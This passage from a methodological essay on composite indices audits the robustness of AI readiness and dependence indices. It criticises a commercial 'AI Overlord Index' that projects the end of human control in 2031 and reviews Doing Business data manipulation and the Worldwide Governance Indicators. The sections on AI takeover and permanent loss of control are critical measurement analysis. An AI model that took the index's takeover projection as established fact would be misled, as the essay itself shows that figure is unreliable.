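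Adeleke and colleagues attribute the effect of the geometric mean mainly to the many zeros in their survey data. The auditors had already reduced this effect by adding 50 to every pillar score before taking the mean and subtracting 50 afterwards. For example, with the official weights, a country with pillar scores of 80, 0 and 40 gets 60 from the arithmetic mean, 0 from an ordinary geometric mean and 55.8 from the adjusted one. Without this adjustment, the ranks would probably have moved more.

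The Copeland result may have a simpler explanation, which is that government AI policy has 60% of the official weight. In the usual version of the rule, which da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe, a country's score is the number of countries it beats minus the number that beat it. If the pillars carry their official weights, the country with the better policy score beats the other in any pair, so the ranking would match the ranking on policy. The audit's version adds up the weights of the pillars a country wins, which still favours policy, but less strongly.

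If one country is ahead of another on every pillar, changing the pillar weights or the rule for combining pillars can't affect their order. Choices made earlier could, because each pillar score is an average of several indicators, and different weights or goalposts for those indicators could put the other country ahead on a pillar. Adeleke and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that methodological choices can't affect the order in such cases.

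The published intervals come from only 15 of the 47 models, the ones with linear normalisation and an arithmetic mean. Adeleke and colleagues also drop each country's highest and lowest ranks, which leaves 13 ranks per country.

| Country | Official rank | Published interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| Germany | 6 | 6–8 |
| Estonia | 10 | 5–20 |
| Switzerland | 19 | 7–19 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
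| Ukraine | 44 | 26–49 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |
| Afghanistan | 134 | 133–134 |

Under the linear models, about 35% of countries shift by more than ten places. The official rank can also lie at one end of the interval, which readers can't tell from the rank alone. For example, Switzerland is officially 19th, but none of the 13 models ranks it lower and at least one ranks it 7th.

Adeleke and colleagues say they left out the other models because intervals from linear models are easier to interpret and match the method the index uses. These reasons have some merit. An uncertainty analysis should cover choices that a builder could defend, and rank-based methods discard information about how far apart countries are. Someone with good reasons to let strong policy make up for weak civil society might also say that a geometric mean measures something else.

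But I don't think these reasons justify leaving out the geometric mean. It is a defensible choice, since the Human Development Index uses it, and whether strengths should offset weaknesses is one of the main questions about any such index. Matching the official method is also a poor criterion for a test of that method. Adeleke and colleagues don't exclude every departure from it, since the 15 models include equal weights, which they call a stress test. The intervals therefore show how far ranks depend on normalisation and weights, assuming arithmetic averaging, and the index should label them that way. It should also include a wider interval for each country that covers the geometric models.

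The 47 models don't test every choice. They all use the same estimates for missing data. When the auditors replaced these estimates with zeros in a separate check, Antigua and Barbuda and the State of Palestine each moved by ten places or more. In another check, the auditors left out one indicator at a time. Removing the share of low-carbon energy had the largest effect, but it moved countries by only 34 places in total, or about a quarter of a place per country. So single indicators matter much less here than the weights and the aggregation rule.

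### The AI Overlord Index

Bureau of AI's *The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (2026) claims to measure the loss of human control. It puts AI's takeover at 40.5 out of 100 and projects that human control will end in December 2031. Bureau of AI is a website about AI governance with a section on vendors. It lists only its own name as the author of the index and of *Generative AI Governance*, an article that appears with a banner advertisement for a security-testing kit. Readers have to fill in a form, at no charge, to see the explanations of the weights and the method.

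The index combines 12 measures in five parts:

| Part | Example of what it tracks | Weight | Score, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does on its own | Code changes opened by AI agents on GitHub | 32% | 65.3 |
| What AI can do | Epoch AI's capability scores | 22% | 51.0 |
| How much we lean on it | Share of US businesses that use AI | 20% | 24.8 |
| What AI broke | Court cases with AI-made-up material | 14% | 16.5 |
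| Money and compute | Big technology companies' capital spending | 12% | 54.3 |

The weighted average is 45.9. The publisher then deducts 5.4 points for AI rules in force, which it measures with a "brakes gauge" that stands at 39.2. The published figures imply this formula:

index = weighted average × (1 − 0.3 × brakes gauge / 100)

The formula reproduces the index to within rounding for all 13 months for which the publisher lists the components. The 0.3 is in effect another weight, because it limits how much rules can count. If it were 0.5, the index would be 36.9.

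The publisher did test the weights, and reports that if they move by up to ten percentage points, 80% of the results fall between 37.8 and 43.5. This is more than many indices offer, but the test is narrow. Other choices give these results, all after the deduction for rules:

| Version | Index |
|---|---|
| As published | 40.5 |
| Equal weights | 37.4 |
| Weighted geometric mean of the scores | 36.3 |
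| Weighted geometric mean on the reversed scale | 43.2 |
| Lowest result with every weight within ten points of the published one | 33.6 |
| Highest result with every weight within ten points of the published one | 47.4 |

Equal weights, the most obvious alternative, would cut the weight on what AI does on its own by 12 points, which puts them outside both the test and the reported range. That range covers 80% of the results but less than half of the full range, which runs from 33.6 to 47.4.

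The direction of change is more robust than the level. Two of the five parts fell in October 2026, so October doesn't dominate September. But the index still rises by at least 0.3 points for every set of weights within ten points of the published ones.

The projected date is much less robust. It depends on the assumption that the index will keep rising by 11.5 points a year, as it did over the previous 12 months, until it reaches 100. If the publisher used the last 24 months instead, the date would be about August 2030. Using the last six months would give mid-2031, and using the whole period since November 2022 would give mid-2032. With a short window, the date can also move later even when the index rises. This happened in October, when the projected end of human control moved a month later because the 12-month increase had fallen from 11.9 to 11.5 points.

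The date also depends on the endpoints. Zero is each measure's level on 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and 100 is the point where AI "would effectively be in charge of it". That point is hard to define for most of the measures, but each still needed a number. No amount of capital spending puts AI in charge of anything, and courts could catch millions of invented citations while judges still decided every case. If all the upper endpoints were 20% further from zero, the index would be 33.8 and the date would move to about September 2033. If they were 20% closer, the date would be about April 2030.

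The formula also conflicts with the projection. While the brakes gauge stays at 39.2, the index can't exceed 88.2 unless some parts score above 100, the score for AI being fully in charge. The index could therefore reach the score that marks the end of human control only if governments repealed their AI rules or some parts scored above 100. But rules got stricter during the 12 months that the publisher extrapolates, raising the brakes gauge from 31.7 to 39.2. The projection therefore assumes that rules keep getting stricter at the same pace, even though its final score requires there to be no rules.

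The index can also move when a new measure joins, even if nothing has changed in the world. Measures enter when their data begin, which was January 2025 for OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many AI models, and November 2025 for the current US Census question on business use. If a part averages two measures that stand at 20 and 30, and a third joins at 80, the part jumps from 25 to 43.3 in a single month. The index rose by 3.5 points in January 2025, one of its largest monthly increases, though other measures may have contributed. That month falls within the 24-month window but outside the 12-month one, so the rise could explain some of the difference between the two dates.

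Statistical offices avoid such jumps by chain-linking, so a new series affects an index only through its changes after it joins. The publisher could do the same, or recompute the whole history using only the measures available from the start and show that line beside the original. If the two lines gave very different dates, readers would know that much of the trend came from changes in which measures were included.

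## Checking that the index measures dependence

An index can give nearly the same results under every choice of weights and formula and still measure the wrong thing. If a builder averages seven indicators of AI use that rise and fall together and calls the result dependence, reweighting will hardly change any country's score, but the index still measures use. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index averages four dimensions for 174 countries, and the IMF gets equivalent results from principal component analysis. This shows that the weights matter little, but not that the index measures preparedness for AI.

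Validity is the extent to which an index measures the concept it is named after. Researchers distinguish several types, and each has its own test:

| Type of validity | Test for an index of AI dependence | Failing result |
|---|---|---|
| Content: the indicators cover the whole concept and little else | Experts compare each indicator with the definition | Part of the definition has no indicator, or many indicators describe something else |
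| Convergent: the index agrees with other measures of the same concept | Correlate it with a measure built from separate data, such as auditors' estimates of withdrawal loss | The correlation is low, or is high only because of shared data |
| Discriminant: the index differs from measures of other concepts | Correlate it with income, AI use and quality of government | These explain nearly all the differences between countries |
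| Predictive: the index forecasts the outcomes it should | Compare scores with losses in later outages | Countries with high scores lose no more than countries with low scores |

Nobody has run these tests on an index of AI dependence, but there is evidence on indices of AI readiness, which rate how well prepared countries are to adopt AI or cope with its effects.

### What the indicators cover

Content validity is the easiest type of validity to test because it needs only a definition and a panel of experts. In *Evaluating Government Website Readiness* (2026), 18 experts judged the parts of a proposed measure, and governance scored 0.67, below the threshold. After such a result, an index builder should redefine the part or drop it.

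Some well-known readiness indices might also do poorly on such a check. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* lists the indicators in the IMF's index, which include telephone lines, postal reliability, adult literacy and tariffs. Only one, on research into frontier technologies, refers to AI directly. Much of the list would also suit an index of readiness for online shopping, although general indicators can be relevant, since people need the internet to use most AI systems.

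Experts who review a dependence index should also look for what is missing. An index that covered only withdrawal loss would leave out how well a society could recover, which is half of the definition.

### Do AI readiness indices agree?

Two recent analyses seem to contradict each other. *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), a note from the Inter-American Development Bank, reports average correlations of only 33% to 47% among major rankings, with details in a working paper, *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025). But *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, July 2026) reports that five measures converge on one underlying capacity.

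| | Levy Yeyati | Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Indices from Oxford Insights, the IMF, Stanford, Tortoise Media and the OECD, then also the AGILE governance index and the Global Index on Responsible AI | Indices from Oxford Insights and the IMF, a composite of Stanford data, the UN's E-Government Development Index, broadband subscriptions |
| Countries | Those that each pair of indices shares (single indices cover 36 to 191) | About 149 |
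| Result | Average correlation of 0.47 for the first five indices and 0.33 for all seven | Cronbach's alpha of 0.93; the first principal component explains about 76% of the variance |

Part of the contradiction comes from the choice of statistic. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistent a whole set of measures is, and it rises with the number of measures. If they all have the same spread:

alpha = number of measures × average correlation / [1 + (number of measures − 1) × average correlation]

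With five measures, an alpha of 0.93 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.73. Levy Yeyati's average correlations of 0.47 and 0.33 correspond to alphas of 0.82 and 0.78. Many researchers accept any alpha above 0.7, so even the seven indices that are said to disagree would count as consistent.

The rest of the gap, between 0.73 and 0.47, comes from the choice of measures and countries. Several of Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues' measures share data. The IMF's index includes broadband subscriptions and UN figures on online services and schooling, and Oxford's index uses the UN's telecommunications data, according to *Data Critique*. If two indices each take half their content from the same source and the other halves are unrelated, they will correlate at 0.5. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the UN index overlaps with Oxford's and say a high correlation between them is to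 be expected.

Levy Yeyati's comparisons often cover fewer countries, because Stanford's index has only 36 and the OECD's 44. Correlations tend to be lower among similar countries. For example, if scores on one index vary half as much in the smaller group as in the larger one, a correlation of 0.73 falls to 0.47, which is Levy Yeyati's average for five indices. Narrower samples could therefore in principle explain the whole gap, though the indices also measure different things.

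Oxford's and the IMF's indices, the only pair in both analyses, correlate at 0.93 in Levy Yeyati's data and 0.86 in Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues'. Tortoise's and Stanford's, which both emphasise research and the AI industry, correlate at 0.88. But Tortoise's index correlates at only 0.05 with the OECD's, which covers digital technology in general, and the Global Index on Responsible AI correlates at −0.44 with Stanford's. "AI readiness" therefore seems to refer to at least two concepts, one about institutions and infrastructure and the other about the size of the AI industry. This doesn't explain all the disagreement between indices, however, since the parts of six indices that cover innovation and research correlate at only 0.58 on average.

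Rankings can exaggerate the disagreement between indexes that cover different numbers of countries. Levy Yeyati gives India a spread of 61 places because it ranks 4th on Stanford's index and 65th on the IMF's, but Stanford's covers 36 countries and the IMF's covers 191.

Neither the high nor the low figures show whether the indices are valid. A better convergent test for a dependence index would be to report its plain correlation, across the same countries, with a second measure built from separate data.

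### Governance, wealth or AI?

Readiness indices might also agree because they all measure how rich and well governed a country is. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (Shin, 2026) cites Brik's *Measuring governance or wealth?* (2026) as showing that the indices follow national wealth and governance so closely that we can't assume they add information.

*Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025) tested 67 historical, political and economic characteristics as predictors of the IMF's 2023 scores. Life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 were among the robust predictors. Long-term development may really prepare countries for AI, but if conditions in 1960 can predict an index, its builders need to show that it measures more than development.

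*Artificial Intelligence Does Not Mature on Its Own* reports that four general indices explain 95% of the variation in a Latin American AI index across 17 countries. Four unrelated variables would explain about 25% by chance in a sample this small, so the overlap is real, although one of the four indices is itself an AI readiness index.

Levy Yeyati finds a weaker link with wealth. Income per person and whether a country is in Latin America together explain 43% of the variation in the IMF's index, 39% in Oxford's and only 3% in Stanford's. These figures may be unreliable, because the working paper elsewhere gives a sample of 306 countries outside Latin America, which is more than there are in the world.

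To control for income, a builder can calculate a partial correlation, which removes the part of a relationship that income accounts for:

partial correlation = (r1 − r2 × r3) / √[(1 − r2²) × (1 − r3²)]

Here r1 is the correlation between the index and outage losses, r2 the correlation between the index and income, and r3 the correlation between losses and income. If these are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, the partial correlation between the index and losses, controlling for income, is only 0.09. An index that seemed to predict losses fairly well would add almost nothing to a prediction based on income alone.

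Mandon uses a related method. A regression predicts each country's IMF score from its economic complexity, meaning how much knowledge its exports and research involve. A country counts as an overperformer if its score is higher than predicted and also above both the average and the median of its income group. Rwanda, Ghana and India qualify, although many richer countries have higher scores.

A dependence index should use such adjustments for testing but not for its published scores. Rich countries may depend more on AI because they can afford more of it, in which case subtracting the effect of income would remove real dependence. A rich country that would lose 40% of its output without AI has a serious problem even if that loss is normal for countries with similar incomes.

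The choice of outcome matters too. Shin tests how much the IMF's AI preparedness index helps explain output per person in 144 countries, leaving out the index's human capital dimension to avoid double counting. Beyond physical capital, human capital explains another 1.1 percentage points of the variation and AI preparedness another 1.5. But an index explains national output better the more closely it tracks wealth, so losses during outages would be a fairer test of dependence.

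### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index shows that even a real emergency can be hard to interpret. Published in October 2019, the index scored 195 countries on their preparedness for epidemics and ranked the United States first. It had some predictive validity for earlier diseases, as PHCC, a public health research centre in New Zealand, found that the share of deaths due to communicable diseases was 4.8% lower for each 10-point rise in the index.

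The Global Health Security Index seemed to fail as a measure of preparedness during COVID-19. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) reached that conclusion for OECD countries. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the index with another measure of preparedness. The two measures had a correlation of 0.82 with each other. Their correlations with deaths per million were 0.31 and 0.37, but a useful measure of preparedness should have a negative correlation with deaths. Two indices can therefore agree closely even when neither predicts the outcome.

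The result also depended on when researchers measured it. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, studied major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021.

Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute most of the puzzle to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks in highly developed countries. A well-prepared country may also record more of its COVID-19 deaths, which makes it look worse. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for these problems step by step, with income before the pandemic held constant:

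| Deaths in the 300 days after a country's first case | Death rate ratio for each 10% on the index | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |
| Corrected for incomplete reporting | 0.93 | 0.83–1.04 |
| Corrected for reporting and age | 0.90 | 0.81–1.00 |

A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths. The corrections reverse a result that was slightly in the unexpected direction, though the last interval only just reaches 1.

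The best-known reanalysis, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), covers 183 countries and accounts for their age structures. It uses excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without a pandemic, as PHCC explains, which captures deaths that official COVID-19 counts missed. According to the index's own website, GHS Index, the study found that the vast majority of countries with strong capacities had lower pandemic mortality than less prepared ones.

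These corrections are convincing because they are justified independently of the result. COVID-19 killed far more old people than young ones, and countries that tested few people missed many deaths. But researchers made the corrections after the index had seemed to fail, and some of Ledesma's co-authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index. Five such choices with two options each would allow 32 versions of the result, and some may look good by chance. The index also fits islands less well, possibly because it gives too little weight to the ability to close borders, which would be a failure of content validity.

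Using outages of AI systems to measure dependence would have similar problems. An outage at nine in the morning in Berlin happens at three in the morning in New York, so Germany would appear more dependent than the United States. Organisations that monitor their work closely would also report more losses than those that don't notice their mistakes.

### A validation plan for AI dependence

The builder can register predictions before an outage to avoid choosing corrections after seeing the results. These would specify the index scores, the outcome to be measured, the period, any corrections for time zones or industry mix, and the result that would count as failure. For example, the builder could predict that if the two largest AI suppliers fail for at least four working hours, organisations in the most dependent third of countries will lose at least 5 percentage points more output than those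 in the least dependent third. A smaller difference would count against the index.

One outage would rarely be enough to test the index. With 30 countries, an observed correlation of 0.5 between scores and losses has a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.73, so the index could be nearly useless or good. The builder should combine several outages and count every one that meets the registered conditions, including those where the index predicted losses poorly.

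Long outages are rare, so the plan also needs withdrawal drills, in which organisations switch off their AI systems on purpose. Choosing participants at random from all organisations that use AI would be better than asking for volunteers, who probably have stronger fallbacks. The dates should be random too, because staff who know the date can finish urgent work early. Hospitals could keep the AI system running out of sight, with a supervisor who restores access if a patient is at risk. Measurement should continue for some weeks afterwards to catch postponed work and errors.

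Suppose 20 departments with high predicted dependence lose an average of 30% of their output in a drill, and 20 with low predicted dependence lose 15%. If losses within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference has a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 24 points. That would be good evidence for the index within those organisations, but a one-week drill couldn't show what happens after a year.

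For lost control, auditors can plant errors again, as long as they remove them before anyone acts on the decisions. They need many cases, because an office that catches 10 of 50 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 10% to 30%. Halving that range takes four times as many cases. The builder can't validate the lost-control score with the same results used to calculate it, so the validation needs new cases, preferably in other offices. Outage data that the builder has already used to set weights can't be used for validation either.

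Auditors could also test directly whether managers' formal authority to take decisions back from an AI system works in practice. They could have managers order staff to take back one type of decision, then check a week later how many of those cases people decide themselves.

Finally, the index has to beat a single indicator. This invented example compares predictions of output lost in a drill:

| Sector | Predicted from AI use alone | Predicted from the index | Observed loss |
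|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Hospitals | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Insurance | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Schools | 10% | 15% | 5% |

The average error is 11.3 percentage points for AI use and 6.3 for the index, so the index is worth having even though its error is larger for schools. The builder should also compare the index with income alone and with missing fallback alone. If one indicator predicts losses as well as the index does, publishing that indicator would be cheaper and easier to understand. The builder should repeat the tests every few years, because governments may learn to improve their scores without becoming less dependent.

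### Permanent loss of control

These checks cannot validate an index as a forecast of permanent loss of control across a whole society. Establishing predictive validity requires comparing many cases with different outcomes, and such a loss might happen only once. Afterward, the people checking the forecast might no longer have reliable information or the authority to act on it. Waiting for the loss to happen in order to test the index would also defeat its purpose as a warning.

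The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence too. Thirty years without a permanent loss of control would still be compatible with a chance of almost 10% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. So a year without a catastrophe doesn't confirm that a low score for that year was right.

Researchers can still test the argument's claims about smaller, reversible losses of control. They can check whether offices with worse lost-control scores take longer to reverse an AI system's decisions, and whether some never reverse them. They can also register the prediction that losses of control spread between domains, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. If these predictions fail repeatedly, researchers have little reason to trust the index about larger losses.

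If they succeed, the builder still has to extrapolate from small losses to large ones. A welfare office that can't take back its decisions can get help from a ministry, a court or a neighbouring office that still knows how to do the work, but a society that had lost control in all its institutions would have no outside help. An index that predicts recovery well in single offices could therefore badly underestimate how hard recovery would be for a whole society.

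## What went wrong with earlier governance indices

An index can pass every test before publication and still go wrong afterwards because its producers change the method or come under pressure over the results. Both happened to the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. Critics of the Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators and of the best-known democracy ratings worry instead that the people doing the scoring share the same mistakes. An index of AI dependence or lost control could have any of these problems.

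### Chile's rank in Doing Business

Doing Business ranked about 190 economies by how easy it was to start and run a company, and some governments rewrote laws to climb the ranking. Between 2006 and early 2018, Chile's rank moved between 25th and 57th. *How World Bank Unfairly Influenced Its Own Competitiveness Rankings*, a newspaper article reprinted by the Oakland Institute, reports that the rank consistently got worse under the socialist president Michelle Bachelet and better under the conservative Sebastián Piñera. It also reports that Paul Romer, then the World Bank's chief economist, couldn't defend the integrity of the process that led to changes in the method.

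Romer then recalculated the ranking with the method held fixed. Chile had fallen by 21 to 23 places since 2013 in the published ranking, depending on the end year, but fell by 5 in his recalculation. In *Doing Business*, Romer calls his figures illustrations, not official results. Sandefur and Wadhwa rebuilt the rankings from 2006 to 2018 with one method and one set of countries, and attributed Chile's swings to changes in the method rather than in the country's laws.

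Augusto López-Claros, who had overseen the report, conceded that the new methods explained part of the fall. But Chile had made only 2 reforms over four editions, while Mexico had made 8 and Colombia 6, according to Mother Jones' *Lopez-Claros Replies to Charges of Gaming World Bank Rankings* (2018). López-Claros denied that anyone had targeted Chile, noting that the Bank had been negotiating with Bachelet's government to open a research centre in Santiago. These replies are compatible with Romer's figures. Reforms elsewhere can help explain the 5 places Chile lost under an unchanged method, but not the other 16 to 18.

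Another defence, published by the Center for Global Development, is that an external assessment in 2013 had recommended broader indicators, that the Bank had consulted widely before adopting them, and that readers shouldn't compare ranks across different methods. The new indicators may well have been improvements. But people read an annual ranking mainly to see who has moved up or down, so they were unlikely to heed a warning against comparing years.

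A change in method can reorder countries even when an index's producers have no bad intent. Suppose one country scores 80 on both of an index's indicators and a second country scores 75 on both. The producers then add an equally weighted indicator for reliable electricity, on which the first country scores 40 and the second 75. The first country's index drops from 80 to 66.7, below the second country's 75, although nothing has changed in either country.

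An AI dependence index will often need new indicators because AI keeps changing. Whenever the method changes, the builder should calculate the new edition with both the old and new methods and publish both results, so that readers can see how much of a country's movement in the index comes from the change in method.

### Changed data in the 2018 and 2020 editions

In June 2020, World Bank staff reported irregularities in two editions of Doing Business. The Bank paused the report and later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for the firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. They did not re-check the data, because the Bank's own reviews had already found the irregularities.

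In the final draft of the 2018 edition, China had fallen from 78th to 85th. The Bank was negotiating an increase in its capital at the time, and China's support mattered. Machen and colleagues describe three attempts to improve the rank:

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Include Hong Kong's data in China's | China would have ranked 70th, but management rejected the idea for political reasons |
| Use the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores instead of a weighted average | Other countries would have gained too, so staff dropped the idea |
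| Change three data points on starting a business, credit law and taxes | China's score rose by nearly a point and its rank returned to 78th |

For the third attempt, a small group of managers looked for data points that could reasonably be questioned and whose revision would least affect other countries. One concerned a law that existed only in China, so reading it more generously affected no other country. The rule about cities was harder to abuse because it applied to everyone. An index based on many judgements about individual countries is therefore easier to manipulate than one based on general rules.

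Small changes could also shift a country's rank. In an index that averages ten topics equally, adding about 3.3 points to each of three topics raises the total by one point. Where many countries have similar scores, one point can move a country up several places.

Machen and colleagues conclude that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and one of her advisers had pressed for the changes. Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship ‘doing business’ report after investigation* reports that Georgieva disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role. The investigators found no evidence that the Bank's president had directly ordered improper changes, but think his aides acted on what they believed he wanted.

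For the 2020 edition, Jordan was first on a draft list of the countries that had improved most. According to the investigation, a senior manager told staff to find a way to move it down. When a check confirmed Jordan's data, staff raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters that the ranking measured. The same manager doubted that three of Azerbaijan's reforms were real and had staff leave them out, which lowered the country's score by nearly two points and took it off the list. The manager also brought forward a change in method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Staff said this broke the Bank's policy, but nobody could produce a written rule against it.

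The World Bank ended Doing Business on 16 September 2021, the date of its *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018* (2021). Machen and colleagues had recommended, among other things, written procedures, outside audits and keeping the ranks within the team until the report was final. The builder of a dependence index can go further and lock the data and the formula before anyone calculates a rank. Every later correction should go into a public log with its reason and its effect on each country.

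Such a log would also allow a simple statistical check. Honest corrections should lower scores about as often as they raise them. If ten late corrections affected governments that buy advice from the publisher, nine or more would raise the score by chance only about 1% of the time. It would be better still if the publisher sold no advice to governments or AI companies that want a particular score.

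### What B-READY changed

The World Bank replaced Doing Business with Business Ready, or B-READY, which first appeared in 2024 and covered 50 economies. It gives each economy separate scores for its regulations, its public services and how efficiently the two work in practice, but no overall ranking. Lawder's *World Bank launches new business climate survey* reports that Hungary, Estonia and Singapore each led one category in the first edition. The data come from surveys of firms and questionnaires for experts, and a public manual explains how the Bank produces and protects them.

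The World Bank published the latest edition, *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025*, on 29 December 2025. It covers 101 economies. The Bank calls it an interim edition, promises a fuller one for 2026, and aims to cover about 180 economies by 2027.

The written procedures probably protect B-READY better than the separate scores do. A government unhappy with its rank can complain about three scores as easily as one, and others can still calculate a total if B-READY leaves it out. In February 2026 a Philippine newspaper ran the headline *PHL to ‘Do More’ After 53rd Rank in B-READY Report*. If the builder of a dependence index publishes only a dashboard, journalists may combine the indicators themselves, using untested weights.

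### Weighting sources by their agreement

The Worldwide Governance Indicators, which first appeared in 1999, rate more than 200 economies on six dimensions, such as the rule of law and control of corruption. They combine 35 existing sources, including expert ratings and surveys of households and firms.

The method is an unobserved components model, a relative of the latent-variable models that Epoch AI uses for AI capability. Kaufmann and Kraay (2024), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, describe it. Each source counts as a noisy signal of how good a country's governance really is:

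source's rating = a + b × (governance + error)

The constants a and b convert the source's scale into common units. Once the ratings are in those units, each source gets this weight:

weight = (1 / its error variance) / (1 + sum of 1 / error variance for all sources)

A source with smaller errors gets more weight. Nobody can observe the errors, so the model infers them from how closely the sources agree. If two sources correlate strongly, the model treats both as accurate. This works only if their errors are independent.

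Suppose two sources correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.5 with a third. At least two explanations fit these correlations equally well. The first two sources may be more accurate than the third. Or all three may be equally accurate, but the people who produce the first two read each other's reports and repeat each other's mistakes. The right weights are very different:

| Explanation | Weight on each of the first two sources | Weight on the third | Margin of error |
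|---|---|---|---|
| The first two are more accurate | 0.42 | 0.05 | ±0.53 |
| The first two share errors | 0.19 | 0.31 | ±0.91 |

The weights add up to less than 1 because the model gives the rest to the world average, which is zero here. The model always assumes the first explanation. If the second is true, the model gives the least weight to the source that should get the most, and its margin of error is over 40% too small.

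Kaufmann and Kraay acknowledge that the data can't separate real agreement from shared error, so they test for shared error indirectly. They assume that experts are more likely to copy from other experts than from surveys of firms. If experts agreed with one another much more than with the firms, copying would be a likely reason. They find no clear evidence of copying. The test is sensible, but it would miss any error that experts and the firms' managers share, for example because both have read about the same corruption scandal.

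The weights matter little. When Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, gave all sources equal weight, the results correlated at 0.97 or higher with the model's results for every dimension. Shared errors would therefore distort the margins of error more than the ranking of countries by the sources' pooled opinions, and those margins are already wide. Kaufmann and Kraay report that only 0.2% of countries' one-year changes and 13% of their changes between 1996 and 2023 are statistically significant.

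An index of AI dependence that combined ratings from several institutes would face the same problem, because the institutes' experts probably read the same few reports about AI. The builder should ask each institute what its raters rely on, and count institutes that rely on each other as one source. The Worldwide Governance Indicators similarly leave out Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index and other sources that are compiled from existing ones.

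### Do the six indicators measure six things?

Kaufmann and Kraay define governance as "the traditions and institutions by which authority in a country is exercised". Critics find the concepts too vague. Kurtz and Schrank (2007), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions*, call the indicators arguably the best possible case for measuring governance through perceptions, but they first question how the producers explain what they are measuring. Melissa Thomas argued in 2010 that nobody had shown the indicators measure the concepts they are named after.

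*The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Langbein and Knack, 2010) tested whether the six dimensions are separate. It used factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind correlated measures, and found that all six appear to measure the same broad concept.

The producers, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, have answered both charges. *Growth and Governance* (2006) accuses Kurtz and Schrank of shifting between definitions themselves, from corruption to the quality of public administration to the state's ability to carry out its goals. *Response to* (2010), the reply to Langbein and Knack, begins by distinguishing correlation from causation. Dimensions can be distinct and still rise together if one affects another, for example if governments that answer to voters become less corrupt.

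This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the raters can tell the dimensions apart. The latest revision makes this even harder to show, because an indicator can now count towards two dimensions, which raises the correlations between them.

A builder can avoid the dispute by testing raters on cases where dependence and lost control differ. The hospital that can't read its scans without AI, for example, should score high for dependence and low for lost control, and the welfare office that lets AI pick whom to investigate should get the opposite scores. If raters give both cases similar scores on both measures, the definitions need revising.

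### Business bias and the halo effect

Kurtz and Schrank also argued that the ratings reflect the views of businesspeople, who may see low taxes and light regulation as good governance. Kaufmann and colleagues replied that only 11 of their 31 sources at the time were firm surveys or commercial rating agencies. They also found that one large survey of firms' views on government effectiveness correlated at 0.7 with a survey of ordinary people in 23 African countries, and at about 0.75 with ratings by the World Bank and the African Development Bank. It correlated at 0.74 and 0.43 with two other surveys of firms, so businesspeople don't seem to share a distinct view.

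These figures make it unlikely that firms and citizens mean completely different things by good government, but they don't rule out a moderate bias. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variation unexplained, and it wouldn't change if firms marked every country down by the same amount.

The remaining criticism was that the ratings suffered from a halo effect, in which raters think well of a government because the economy has been growing. Kurtz and Schrank found that countries with faster growth in the previous two years got better ratings. When Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the analysis for all six indicators over seven years, 32 of 42 regressions showed the same effect. When they then used the logarithm of income and a measure of schooling that raised the sample from about 100 countries to about 150, only 6 regressions still showed it, and 7 showed the reverse. Even in the original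 analysis, growth explained at most 5.6% of the differences in government effectiveness between countries.

That is reassuring for comparisons between countries, which differ a lot and change slowly. A halo effect could matter more for an index of lost control, which mainly has to detect change over time. If people lose their say while the economy grows, as in Kulveit and colleagues' milder scenario, experts impressed by the growth could report that people are still in control. The builder should check whether control ratings rise after a year of fast growth even where the results of planted-error tests stay the same.

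### The 2025 revision

The World Bank revised the Worldwide Governance Indicators in December 2025. The old method set the world average to zero every year, so it couldn't show a decline that affected all countries equally. Jiang and colleagues let the average move and keep each source's parameters fixed over time. They also add a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 and 100 represent hypothetical countries with the worst and best possible ratings on every globally representative source. These changes fix the old method's problem, which also makes min-max scaling within each year unsuitable for a dependence index.

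More questionably, the team also removed 27 political indicators, mostly because research had not clearly linked them to economic or development outcomes or because they were too broad. The dropped subjects include the right to assemble peacefully. The removal has little effect on the scores, since the affected dimensions correlate at 0.99 with and without these indicators. But if governance indicators are chosen for their links to development, the resulting index can be expected to correlate with development. Applying the same rule to measures of lost control might remove the indicators that show people losing their say in a growing economy.

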